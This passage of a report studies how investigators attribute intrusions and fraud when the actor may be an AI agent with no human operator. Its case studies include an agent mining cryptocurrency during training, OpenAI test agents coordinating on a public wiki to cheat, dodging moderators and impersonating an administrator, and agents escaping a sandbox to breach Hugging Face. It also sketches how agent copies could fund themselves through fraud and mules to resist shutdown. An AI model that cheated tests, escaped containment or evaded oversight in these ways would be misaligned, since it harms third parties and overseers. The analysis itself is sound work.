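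Analysts can also enter a motive that nobody has observed. *Topic Specific Guidance*, a set of worked examples for VERIS users, treats the theft of a laptop from a car as the work of an unaffiliated outsider with a financial motive. The analyst hasn't identified the thief, so they assume a typical one. This is a sensible guess for laptops, but the analyst records it in the same form as a finding, and it then contributes to the statistics that later analysts consult.

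Ordinary motives are by far the most common in those statistics. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* puts the overall figures at 88 percent financial and 13 percent espionage, which add up to more than 100 because a breach can have several motives. Verizon notes that motives "tend to mirror who is behind the attack". When analysts have inferred the motive from the presumed actor, or the actor from the presumed motive, the agreement between them is not evidence that either is correct.

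The type of victim also affects what analysts expect. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), espionage accounts for 21 percent of breaches in education and 2 percent in healthcare. An analyst who knows these figures would be more tempted to blame a foreign spy when an AI agent takes over a university's GPU servers.

### The human name on the bank's form

Banks have a more specific duty than security teams because they must find out whose money they are handling. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, asks them to identify each customer's beneficial owner. This is roughly the natural person (a human being, not a company or other legal entity) who ultimately owns or controls the customer, or for whom a transaction takes place. The definition is meant to defeat shell companies, so the bank has to keep looking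 until it reaches a human, however many companies own one another.

If the customer is a company, the bank looks first for people who own a controlling share. If it finds none, or doubts that the shareholders are really in charge, it looks for people who control the company in some other way. If that fails too, it identifies the senior managing official.

This fallback makes sense for a business with thousands of small shareholders, none of whom controls it, because the bank still needs to know who runs the business and whom to call. The rule doesn't make the manager an owner, and a careful bank notes why it recorded the manager. But a later reader may mistake the name on the form for evidence of control.

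Suppose an agent pays a stranger 200 dollars to register a company and sign as its director. It pays another stranger to direct a second company that holds the first one's shares, and emails instructions to both directors. The bank follows the chain of ownership, finds nobody who owns or controls either company, and enters the first director's name, as the fallback requires. The form now names someone who has never chosen a supplier or made a decision about the company's money, although the accurate answer would be "none".

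A bank could refuse such a customer, and often should. If the rules let companies declare that they had no owner, money launderers would do so. FATF's approach ensures that somebody is answerable for an account, even if that person doesn't direct any of its activity.

### Mules, stolen identities and paid helpers

Criminals have long put other people between themselves and the money. A money mule receives stolen funds in a personal account and passes them on, usually keeping a small share. Some know what they are doing, while others believe they have found a job processing payments or are helping someone they met online. Police often find the mule first, because the mule's name is on the account.

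A victim of identity theft may not know that an account exists in their name. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR*, a summary of the 2026 survey, describes how North Korean workers used about 15,000 stolen identities to pass technical interviews and get remote jobs. Local accomplices kept the employers' computers in "laptop farms" so that the workers appeared to be nearby. The workers intended to send their wages home to fund the state. An investigator who looked only at the names on the contracts would have accused the identity-theft victims, and tracing the computers only as far as the laptop farms would have identified just the accomplices.

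Cases like this give investigators good reason to keep looking for someone further along the chain. Human criminals use false beneficiaries to hide the real one. An agent could use the same mules, stolen names and helpers because it needs a bank account or someone to pass an identity check, with no real beneficiary to hide. The investigator would see the same chain of people either way.

Questioning the helpers might not establish whether there is a human operator either. A helper could truthfully tell the police about a boss called Daniel, who gave clear instructions, complained about delays and asked after the helper's children. A language model can write all of those messages, so the helper's evidence would show only that someone or something had sent instructions, which the police already knew. A meeting with Daniel in person would be much better evidence of a human operator, although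 he could be another paid helper.

### Ten thousand dollars a month

In a hypothetical example, copies of an agent run a fake online shop. Each month 100 customers pay $100 each for goods that never arrive, and the copies spend all $10,000 on rented servers. They run an open-weight model and split their spending equally among four cloud providers, so no single company can end the activity.

Small sums are enough to keep a few copies running. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, running one GPU continuously costs about 1,460 dollars a month, so 10,000 dollars pays for nearly seven GPUs for a month. If each copy needs its own GPU, the population shrinks when copies earn less than 1,460 dollars a month on average and can grow when they earn more.

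| Who is looking | What they see | What they would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The payment firm | A shop with a plausible owner, followed some weeks later by a rising number of refund claims | The owner is a dishonest trader |
| The bank | Money arriving from the payment firm and leaving for four cloud providers, with no cash withdrawals | This is a small internet business, or, once complaints arrive, a mule's account |
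| Each cloud provider | A customer who pays 2,500 dollars on time and runs an AI model | This is an ordinary software company |
| The police | Complaints about 100 dollars each from many places, and an account holder who has never heard of the shop | A fraudster has stolen the account holder's identity and is still at large |

Each conclusion is reasonable on the evidence available, and most presume an operator. The payment firm closes the shop's account. The bank reports the account holder to the authorities. The police may not pursue losses this small, but if they do, they clear the account holder and record an unknown suspect. The cloud providers have no reason to complain about a paying customer and may never hear from any of the others.

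Suppose one investigator obtains all four sets of records and finds that nobody has taken any money out. The investigator would still have good reason to suspect a person. The fraudster might be reselling the computing power or using the servers for another crime, though this would be less plausible if the investigator found that the servers only run the shop and the agent. A criminal might also be reinvesting everything for now, as the founders of many legitimate companies do. Records of where the money went would not show whether somebody planned to collect later.

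The literal answer to "who gains?" would be the cloud providers, who receive the entire 10,000 dollars. Nobody would accuse them, because they only sold a service. If the copies paid a mule 10 percent to handle the money, the mule would receive 1,000 dollars a month and be the only participant in the crime to profit. A court might well convict the mule, who would deserve some of the blame, but the shop could reopen the following week with someone else's bank account.

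Chocron and colleagues argue that investigators can already trace an individual agent by combining financial trails with platform records, server logs and legal powers, and that the main difficulty is doing this often enough. They define agent attribution as determining "the operator responsible for deploying the agent", a phrase that covers what this report calls a deployer. Their own tracing method searches the logs of companies that host models, so it excludes agents whose model runs on infrastructure the operator controls. In the example, the financial trail would lead to servers rented under false names, and there would be no model company with logs to search.

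### Unspent money

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bitfinex shows why it is risky to assume that no human was behind a crime just because nobody has collected the proceeds.

In August 2016 a hacker took roughly 120,000 bitcoin, then worth about 70 million dollars, from the exchange Bitfinex. Most of the coins then sat untouched for more than five years, as anyone could check on bitcoin's public ledger. An observer in 2020 might have supposed that the thief had died, lost the key or never existed.

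In February 2022 US authorities announced that they had seized about 94,000 of the coins, by then worth billions of dollars, and arrested a married couple in New York, Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan. Both later pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, and Lichtenstein admitted to the hack, which showed that people had held the coins all along.

The couple had good reasons not to spend the stolen bitcoin. Investigators and exchanges were watching the ledger, so moving a large sum risked exposure, and the price of bitcoin had risen enormously. They had laundered some of the money in small steps, and those transfers were stronger evidence for a human operator than the large unspent balance was against one.

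The Bitfinex coins differ from the fake shop's takings because a thief who leaves coins alone can still spend them later, whereas the shop's money has gone to pay server bills and nobody can collect it. "Nobody has cashed out" could describe either case, so investigators need to record whether the proceeds are still there. Even then, an untouched balance could mean that the thief is in hiding, that the thief is dead, or that an agent took the coins and had no use for them.

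### ROME

A company that finds unexplained cryptocurrency mining on its servers will also naturally suspect an intruder who wants money, even when there apparently isn't one. Mining means earning new coins by performing calculations, and criminals often do it on other people's machines so that the victims pay for the electricity and hardware.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes a case in which this suspicion was probably wrong. The team was training ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar work, through reinforcement learning. This method strengthens the behaviour that earns a model high scores on the tasks it attempts. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

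The team first treated this as a conventional security incident and suspected either misconfigured network controls or an outside break-in. Both were reasonable first guesses, and only the break-in required a malicious person. Neither explanation included the possibility that the agent itself had decided to do it.

The violations then recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team compared the firewall alert times with records of the agent's activity and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed the agent initiating the steps that led to the traffic. Mining was neither requested in the agent's tasks nor needed to complete them.

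In the terms used here, Alibaba was both the deployer and the victim, since the mining used computing power the company was paying for. The paper gives no sign of an operator. ROME wasn't an ownerless population either, because Alibaba could stop the training runs.

The evidence comes from a short passage in the team's own long technical paper. The passage omits how much the agent mined and whose wallet would have received the coins. If the wallet belonged to an outsider, the agent might have picked up somebody else's mining program or instructions. The team describes the behaviour as an "instrumental side effect" of training, meaning a step that serves some other goal. But it also reports that mining diverted computing power from training and was unnecessary for the tasks, so it is unclear what goal the mining served. The logs are good evidence of which software acted, but they don't establish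 why it did so.

The team could correct its first guess because it had both the firewall alerts and the agent's own records. Chocron and colleagues point out that different organisations usually hold these two kinds of evidence. If ROME had mined on someone else's servers, their owner would have seen the traffic but not the training records, and would probably have reported a criminal stealing computing power. The agent had also opened a remote-access connection to a machine outside Alibaba's network, which the owner could easily have mistaken for the criminal's command-and-control channel.

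## Looking for the command server

Security staff who find an unexplained connection to an outside machine, like the one ROME opened, want to know who is at the other end. That machine may be a command-and-control (C2) server, from which somebody sends instructions. If so, finding it could lead staff to that person and let them shut down everything that depends on the server.

### How the channel works

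Malware usually contacts its server first, because firewalls block most incoming connections but allow most outgoing ones. Every few minutes or hours, the infected machine sends a short message, called a beacon, to an address written into the program. Usually no command is waiting, and the server sends back an empty reply. When the person who runs the server wants something done, such as copying a folder or flooding a website with traffic, they leave a command there. Each machine collects the command at its next beacon, carries it out and returns the result. A group of machines controlled this way is called a botnet.

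Investigators can use the server to identify a person because somebody rented it, registered its domain name and logged in to write the commands. Each step may have left a name, a payment or an internet address. The server is also a weak point if every infected machine depends on one address, because taking that address away ends the operator's control over all of them at once, whereas cleaning the machines one by one could take years.

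Investigators often take over the address instead of switching it off. They get it by court order, or buy it after the previous holder has let it go, and point it to a server of their own, called a sinkhole. This cuts the operator off, and the infected machines send their beacons to the investigators, who record where the beacons come from and can warn the machines' owners. The malware stays in place because investigators normally send no commands back. Running code on a stranger's computer is illegal in many countries, even if the code removes an infection.

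Criminals and spies have made these addresses harder to seize. Some programs calculate a new list of domain names from the date, so the operator needs to register only one. Others pass commands from one infected machine to the next without a central server. Still others hide the message on a public website. In 2017 the security company ESET described malware from Turla, a spying group widely linked to Russia, that looked for its server's address in a comment on Britney Spears's Instagram page. After cases like this, an analyst who finds odd strings of text on a public page has good reason to suspect that somebody is sending commands.

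### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus was a program that stole banking passwords. US authorities estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers from 2011 onwards and caused losses of more than $100 million. Each infected computer kept a list of others and fetched updates from them, so police couldn't stop the network by seizing one server. If the other computers didn't respond, the program calculated a list of about a thousand domain names, which changed every week, and tried those.

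At the end of May 2014, the FBI, police from several other countries and a group of security companies attacked both systems at the same time. Researchers fed the infected computers false lists that directed them to sinkholes. A US court ordered the companies that manage domain names to redirect the backup addresses as well.

Investigators had also been looking for the gang's leader, whom they knew as Slavik. They traced an email address he had used with a server in Britain that ran the gang's websites to Russian social media accounts in the name of Evgeniy Bogachev. On 2 June 2014 US prosecutors announced charges against Bogachev, who lived in the Black Sea town of Anapa. He has not stood trial, although the US government later offered three million dollars for information leading to his arrest.

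Most of this network's traffic passed between victims' computers, and an analyst who watched only that traffic could have wrongly concluded that nobody was in charge of the programs. Because investigators presumed there was an operator, they kept looking until they found the server that led them to a name.

Within six weeks of the announcement, criminals were spreading a new version that no longer depended on the network of victims' computers. This was good evidence that people were still at work, because GameOver Zeus had fixed code and could not have redesigned its own command channel. A similar change would be weaker evidence if the malware were an AI agent, which might be able to set up a new channel itself.

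### Channel, commander and owner

Investigators looking for a command server can confuse the channel with the people they hope to find through it. A channel is anything that carries messages, including an Instagram comment. A commander is a person who writes the instructions, and so is an operator who is still giving orders. An owner, here, is someone who could end the activity at its source. If the charges are right, Bogachev was both commander and owner, and the channel led investigators to him.

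An operator who gives an agent its entire goal in the first prompt may never need to send it anything else, so failing to find a command server doesn't show that there is no operator.

A server that sends instructions does not always have a person issuing them. An agent that uses a hosted model contacts the model company's server before almost every step and acts on the reply, which can look much like a beacon and a command in a network log. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, copies on weak devices got their instructions in the same way from infected machines with GPUs. An analyst who traced one of those copies to its "command server" would find another victim's computer running the model.

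### The worm that outlived its commander

PlugX is a remote-access program that spies have used for more than 15 years. One variant is a worm that copies itself onto USB drives, so it can reach computers with no internet connection and carry files out of them. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) links the worm to Mustang Panda, a hacking group that many researchers connect to the Chinese state. The worm spread far beyond any plausible targets. *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* (Szappanos, 2023), written for the security company Sophos, reports outbreaks in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

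The samples Sophos described all contacted the same internet address. In September 2023 Aimé and Meslay's team at the French security company Sekoia took it over, at a cost of seven dollars according to The Record. The team expected a few thousand victims, but between 90,000 and 100,000 different addresses contacted the sinkhole every day, and more than 2.5 million did so over six months. Neither figure counts computers, since a home connection may receive a new address every few days and a whole office may share one.

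SecurityWeek reported that the operators no longer had control of this network, but the infected machines kept sending beacons and presumably kept copying the worm to USB drives. Sekoia also saw the flow of requests vary with the time of day, most likely because victims were switching their computers on and off rather than because of anything an operator did.

The worm had lost its commander, but a criminal with seven dollars could still have taken control of the network that somebody else had built. Aimé and Meslay warn that anyone who took over the address, or could intercept the traffic to it, could send the infected machines any command.

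The address also became misleading as evidence. If a company found one of its computers contacting the address in 2024 and checked an older report, it would probably record an ongoing Chinese spying operation. The company might be right about who made the worm, but the beacons were going to researchers in France. French authorities later used Sekoia's work to clean infected machines and, as Security Affairs reported, shared the method with other countries through Europol. They couldn't clean infected USB drives that weren't plugged in, so the worm could return to a cleaned computer.

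For a time, PlugX met much of the definition of an ownerless population. Copies kept running and spreading with nobody directing them, and the victims paid for the electricity. But PlugX only copies itself, sends a beacon and waits for a command. It is not an agent and cannot set itself tasks. An agent with a goal could keep choosing targets and looking for ways into them without hearing from anyone.

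### The wiki message boards

In May and June 2026, AI agents filled DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, with messages to one another. The site is about 25 years old, and hardly anyone still edited it. It runs on a server belonging to Helmut Leitner, a retired developer in Graz, Austria. Four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published their findings on 4 September as *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

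The researchers believe the agents were taking a test that required looking up facts online. According to *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), which quotes the report, the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, and they found a way to write. The questions covered topics such as American wages and education statistics. *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that time limits fell as low as 13 seconds per answer and that later groups of agents received questions earlier groups had already answered. An agent that left its answer on the wiki could therefore save a later one the search. One message gave the answer for Nevada as 20,369, and another agent reported that it had entered the number instantly.

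Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. Activity increased sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week, and fell to zero on 22 June. A last burst of edits, on a different topic, came on 1 and 2 July.

Published totals differ because they measure different things. Cornelißen traces the figure of about 18,000 posts to the researchers' combined count for six wikis, although some news reports gave it for DseWiki alone. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki. The researchers' public dataset contains 14,666 edits, including 13,403 to DseWiki. The agents created about 4,584 pages, compared with the 2,640 that people had written on DseWiki since 2001. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape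 their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) adds that the posts appeared under 3,700 names.

#### How the moderator responded

A human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam, which was sensible given that they were thousands of pages of links from unknown accounts. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that, at the peak, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day by hand while the agents created about 400. The agents replaced the wiki's front page with their own links nine times, and the moderator restored it each time.

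The agents also reacted to the deletions. On 19 June one posted that somebody seemed to be removing pages in alphabetical order and named a backup page whose title began with "ZZZ". Agents also registered an account with almost the same name as one of the site's administrators, according to the news agency dpa's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. A moderator who saw this would naturally suspect a determined person. The backup pages served the same purpose as GameOver Zeus's backup domain names, but the agents apparently improvised the pages, whereas Zeus's programmers had prepared the domain names in advance.

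Asking who gained from the pages might have raised doubts that they were ordinary spam. Spammers usually link to something they want to sell, and it is hard to see who would pay to advertise tables of American wages. But the moderator had no reason to investigate who profited from each link, and deleting the pages was the right response whether a person or an agent had written them. In September Leitner announced that editing the wiki would require a password.

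#### How outsiders traced the agents

The researchers had found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of AI agents. They then had to work out whose agents these were. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies.

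Better evidence came from the timing. *OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a chronology by Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, according to which somebody first visited DseWiki from an OpenAI address on 21 June. The agents stopped posting the next day. If OpenAI had no connection with the agents, its staff would have had to visit by chance the day before thousands of weekly edits stopped. The visit doesn't show how OpenAI learned of the problem or exactly what it did.

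Other investigators used the wiki posts to find more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reported on 9 September that others looked for the same strings of data or obscure questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa.

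A shared question is only a hint, because two companies might test their agents on the same statistics. DeGraff found a much stronger match on a Vanderbilt University page of visitor statistics for a short web link from 2011. The link had received about one visit every other day for 15 years, then received 54,250 visits on 18 June 2026. The statistics included 391 web addresses that appeared in exactly the same form in the agents' wiki posts. Unrelated visitors would be very unlikely to produce so many identical addresses.

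By 9 September the researchers had added newly discovered sites to their report. Byrd told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, that the additions pointed to activity both before and after the period first described. Satter and Seetharaman's six sources agreed only that there were more than ten sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23 previously unreported ones. The group's public list had 30 entries the next day, mostly wikis and link shorteners, and included DseWiki. Reuters could not verify every site.

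Repeated phrases can connect two sites without revealing who ran the agents on either. Axios noted that volunteers could read what the agents had posted on most of the new sites but had not traced the posts to a company. Analysts likewise leave the operator unidentified when they give a group of intrusions a neutral label.

#### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI confirmed after the first report that the agents on DseWiki were its own. It called the episode misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that the company did not say what it had known or when. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such incidents.

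When Satter and Seetharaman asked how many sites the agents had used, OpenAI didn't answer directly. It said a wider review had so far found nothing else that matched the "severity or scale" of the Hugging Face breach. A few hours after Reuters presented its findings, Leitner received an unsigned email from the company. Shortly after the article appeared, the University of Toronto said OpenAI had contacted it about possible activity on its link shortener.

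The search continued into October. Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes edits that the foundation, which runs Wikipedia, believes came from OpenAI's agents. Almost all were tests in areas that general readers don't see, but a few seemed intended to misuse a citation tool. Some agents also wrote notes about their tasks in a public notepad that the foundation hosts. The foundation found no evidence that agents had used its sites to coordinate, so they probably didn't use the notepad for that. OpenAI replied that it was working with the foundation to analyse the activity, according to Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026). The foundation also complained about how much effort it had taken to investigate and attribute the activity, although it already knew which company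 to suspect.

#### A channel with no commander

DseWiki worked as a channel because messages on it changed what other agents did. Some messages told readers where to go if a page disappeared. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge researcher who read some of them, said they resembled "some sort of underground network", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. Satter and Seetharaman thought the behaviour fell short of hacking and was in some ways "closer to spam". As far as anyone has reported, agents wrote the messages, although both comparisons would normally suggest a human organiser.

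If an analyst had treated the wiki as a command server and followed the usual steps, its registration and hosting would have led to Leitner, who provided space and software for six of the affected wikis and had nothing to do with the agents. The agents' own addresses would have led to Microsoft, and perhaps from there to its customer OpenAI, which had deployed the agents and set the test questions but had not asked for the messages. Neither trail would have led to anyone using the wiki to command the agents.

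The analyst might also have found no message telling the agents to meet on this wiki. Willison suggests that training might explain the choice. If posting there helped agents score well, reinforcement learning could have strengthened the habit until new agents were inclined to go there from the start. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If he is right, some of the coordination passed through the model's weights, and a search of network traffic would not reveal it.

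OpenAI's agents used a separate message board when they broke into Hugging Face in July, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### Three questions for investigators

Investigators who find a channel still don't know whether anyone is in command. They can learn more by checking whether instructions come from outside, whether cutting the channel stops the activity, and whether the copies set their own tasks.

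| Case | Do instructions enter from outside? | Does the activity stop when the channel is cut? | Do the copies set their own tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus in 2014 | Yes, from the gang | The gang loses control, but the computers stay infected | No |
| PlugX without its operators | No, unless somebody takes over the address | No, the worm can still copy itself | No |
| The wiki agents | Yes, as test questions, which did not come through the wiki | Not when the moderator deleted pages; apparently yes when OpenAI intervened | In part, since they chose their methods but not the questions |
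| An agent whose operator set a goal and left | Only at the start | No | Yes, in pursuit of that goal |
| An ownerless population | No | No | Yes |

An agent may act on text it reads anywhere, so it can be difficult to tell whether an instruction came from outside. Anyone could edit DseWiki at the time, so a stranger could have opened an account with a name like "OpenAIResearcher" and posted a false answer or a new instruction, and the agents might have followed it. An investigator would need records from the agents to distinguish their messages from a stranger's.

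Cutting a channel is a more active test, but investigators may not know whether it was the only one. If the copies keep operating, they may have a second channel or may not need one. A sudden change of target would be a useful sign of an operator. If scattered copies that cannot contact one another all turn to the same obscure company on the same day, somebody has probably told them to. But if they all start using a newly published software flaw, they may just have read the same advisory, as the copies of Guan and colleagues' worm did.

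After more than a week without activity, the agents returned to the wiki on 1 July with a different topic and made its last edits. OpenAI might have missed some agents when it intervened, or it might have started another test. The edits would look the same either way, and only OpenAI's records could show which explanation is right.

To find out whether copies set their own tasks, researchers could run a captured copy on an isolated network and send it no commands. A copy of PlugX would keep sending beacons and waiting for a reply, but an agent might start looking for other machines, in which case it doesn't need commands to continue. It might still have an absent operator, so the researchers would also have to check whether anyone could return and stop it.

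## The Hugging Face intrusion and other agent breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face recognised almost at once that an AI agent had broken in, but could not tell whose it was. Only OpenAI could stop the agents at the source, and it did not know they were its own until about a week after Hugging Face discovered the intrusion. Both companies later published long accounts, and outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning, so we know a good deal about what each side believed from day to day.

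### An impossible test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can break into software by exploiting a weakness in it. OpenAI explains in its August technical report on the incident that it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

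Many of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of the test were probably impossible, and no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents given an impossible task rarely gave up. They looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service for supplying software packages. From 8 July, they used a flaw in that service to reach the internet, where they collected passwords and access keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed.

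The agents used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to get onto its production servers on 11 July. Less than 13 hours after first running commands on one machine, they had administrator access to several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a similar test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

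OpenAI deployed the agents, but the intrusion had no operator, because nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on another company. OpenAI told each agent to attack a particular program through a particular weakness, and warned that other approaches would fail. One could still argue that OpenAI was the agents' operator, since it told them to hack something and removed safeguards that might have held them back.

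### The warnings of 27 June and 5 July

Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI had already noticed an agent using the messages and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents taking ExploitGym, which were using the package service as a message board and to reach other machines. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

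The agents then used the package service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day responders found unauthorised accounts and software, which meant someone or something had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and launched a rebuilt version. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its security tests on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had found another way out.

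The responders correctly linked the scanning to an internal company test on 27 June, but they underestimated what the agents would do next. Staff expect to see hacking during a security test, and on 5 July the responders seem to have treated the damage mainly as a fault in one service that needed repair. OpenAI writes that its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time, and accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

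If OpenAI had found the same hidden accounts without knowing where they came from, it would probably have assumed a hostile intruder and searched for where else the intruder had been. Knowing that nobody meant any harm may have made the staff less alarmed. OpenAI does not offer this explanation, and there are others, such as the pressure to finish the tests. Even so, the episode shows that giving up the presumption of an operator can be dangerous, because investigators who correctly conclude that there is no human adversary may treat an attack as a malfunction.

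### What Hugging Face stated on 16 July

The intrusion reached Hugging Face over a weekend, and the company detected it early the following week. The table shows how each company understood its situation over the next few days.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Does not know that its agents are involved | An autonomous agent broke in, running on an unknown model |
| 17 July | May be one of the victims, since it is a Hugging Face customer | Has a customer asking whether its data is safe |
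| 19 July | Agents in a test are misusing its research network, with no known link to Hugging Face | Still does not know where the agent came from |
| 20 July | Its own agents were probably responsible | The intruder probably came from OpenAI |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly reported the most unusual feature of the case, that the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". According to the disclosure, the agent carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments and appeared to be built on a framework for security research. The company had reported the incident to the police and hired outside forensic specialists.

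Hugging Face did not know which model the agent used. It suggested either a hosted model that someone had "jailbroken" (tricked into ignoring its rules) or an open-weight model without restrictions. Either way, it wrote, the attacker was "bound by no usage policy". In fact, the model's own developer had switched off some of its safeguards for a test, a possibility the statement did not mention. Hugging Face's two suggestions fitted what people already knew about criminals, who have to get round a company's rules or choose a model that has none.

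Hugging Face had good reason to presume a human operator. Agents run by criminals were already in the news that month, and the security company Sysdig had just reported what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). A person who had launched an agent and left it to run was a much better guess than a test that had escaped from one of the best-known AI companies. Hugging Face also avoided naming a suspect it had no evidence for.

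### What the wording implied

It is harder to say whether Hugging Face believed that a person was behind the agent. Its disclosure refers repeatedly to "the attacker" and "the attacker's agents", as if the agents belonged to somebody, and warns that such tools lower the cost of running a long campaign, which makes most sense if somebody is paying. But the word "attacker" alone is poor evidence of what the company believed, because security staff use it for whatever carries out an attack. In the later account that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face still writes of "attacker actions", although it knew by then that OpenAI's agents had carried them out.

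Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was much clearer when he told Forlini that the company believed it had caught the attack before "the initiating humans were put in the loop". So he thought people had started it and would have become involved later. Forlini also writes in the same article that the agent seemed to have acted without any human initiating the attack. The two statements conflict, and the written disclosure does not settle the matter because it describes how the intrusion was carried out but not who began it.

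Delangue's explanation was plausible, since a defender who acted fast enough against GTG-1002 might have seen none of its human approvals. But Delangue's reasoning also shows how someone can keep presuming a human operator despite evidence that seems to count against one. Hugging Face had found no sign of a human, and he took this to mean that the human had not arrived yet, which an investigator can say about any intrusion that ends early.

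The agents' activity also fell because many of their test runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every agent that Wijk and colleagues identified as a central coordinator of the attack. The researchers do not know why so many stopped then. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed the agents, but from its side of the network it could not have distinguished a test run that had ended from an intruder who had been forced out or had gone dormant.

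Hugging Face also wrote that its analysis had separated real damage from "decoy activity". A decoy is normally something an intruder plants to mislead investigators. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident for heads of security, explains some of the confusing evidence differently in an article for SANS, a security training institute. He writes that the records were full of the agents' monologues and code from the test that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face couldn't tell this code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee describes an adversary that fabricates evidence "without meaning to". If he is right, some of the apparent decoys may not have been intended to mislead anyone.

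Journalists also presumed a human attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that nobody had publicly attributed the attack, but it too referred to "the attacker's agents", and it discussed criminals and hackers working for governments as context. Axios published the article on 20 July, the day the two companies worked out what had happened.

The mistake could have been much more serious. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face's statement of 16 July would not have ruled that out.

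### How the two investigations met

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its data had been affected. It believed it might be a victim, although its own agents had carried out the breach. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, in a chronology based on a talk by OpenAI, but the company's written report gives 17 July.

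On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual requests to the company's own research systems. This alert later led OpenAI to discover the agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in. At first, the company linked the requests to an ExploitGym run but had no reason to connect them with Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents' attacks on its own infrastructure played no part in the break-in. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the tool would not have raised this alert, and the Hugging Face case might have stayed unsolved for much longer.

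Some of the activity on 19 July also came from agents that had not attacked Hugging Face. They ran on a different model in a separate test, and they regained administrator control of the package service with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. An outsider who compared the two episodes would have seen the same tools and stolen keys, and would probably have concluded that a single intruder had returned.

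On 20 July OpenAI's responders searched files from an account that the agents had used as a staging post on an outside storage service. The responders found Hugging Face credentials there and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the same storage account.

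The three matches differ in strength. The agents had found many of their credentials in public places, so an unrelated thief could also have found the two that matched, if those were public. Such a thief could also have found the storage account's login details, which the agents had found in a public archive of leaked text. The name of OpenAI's package service is stronger evidence, because the service was part of an internal research environment and an ordinary criminal would have had little reason to use it. An unrelated intruder might have produced one match by chance but would be very unlikely to produce all three.

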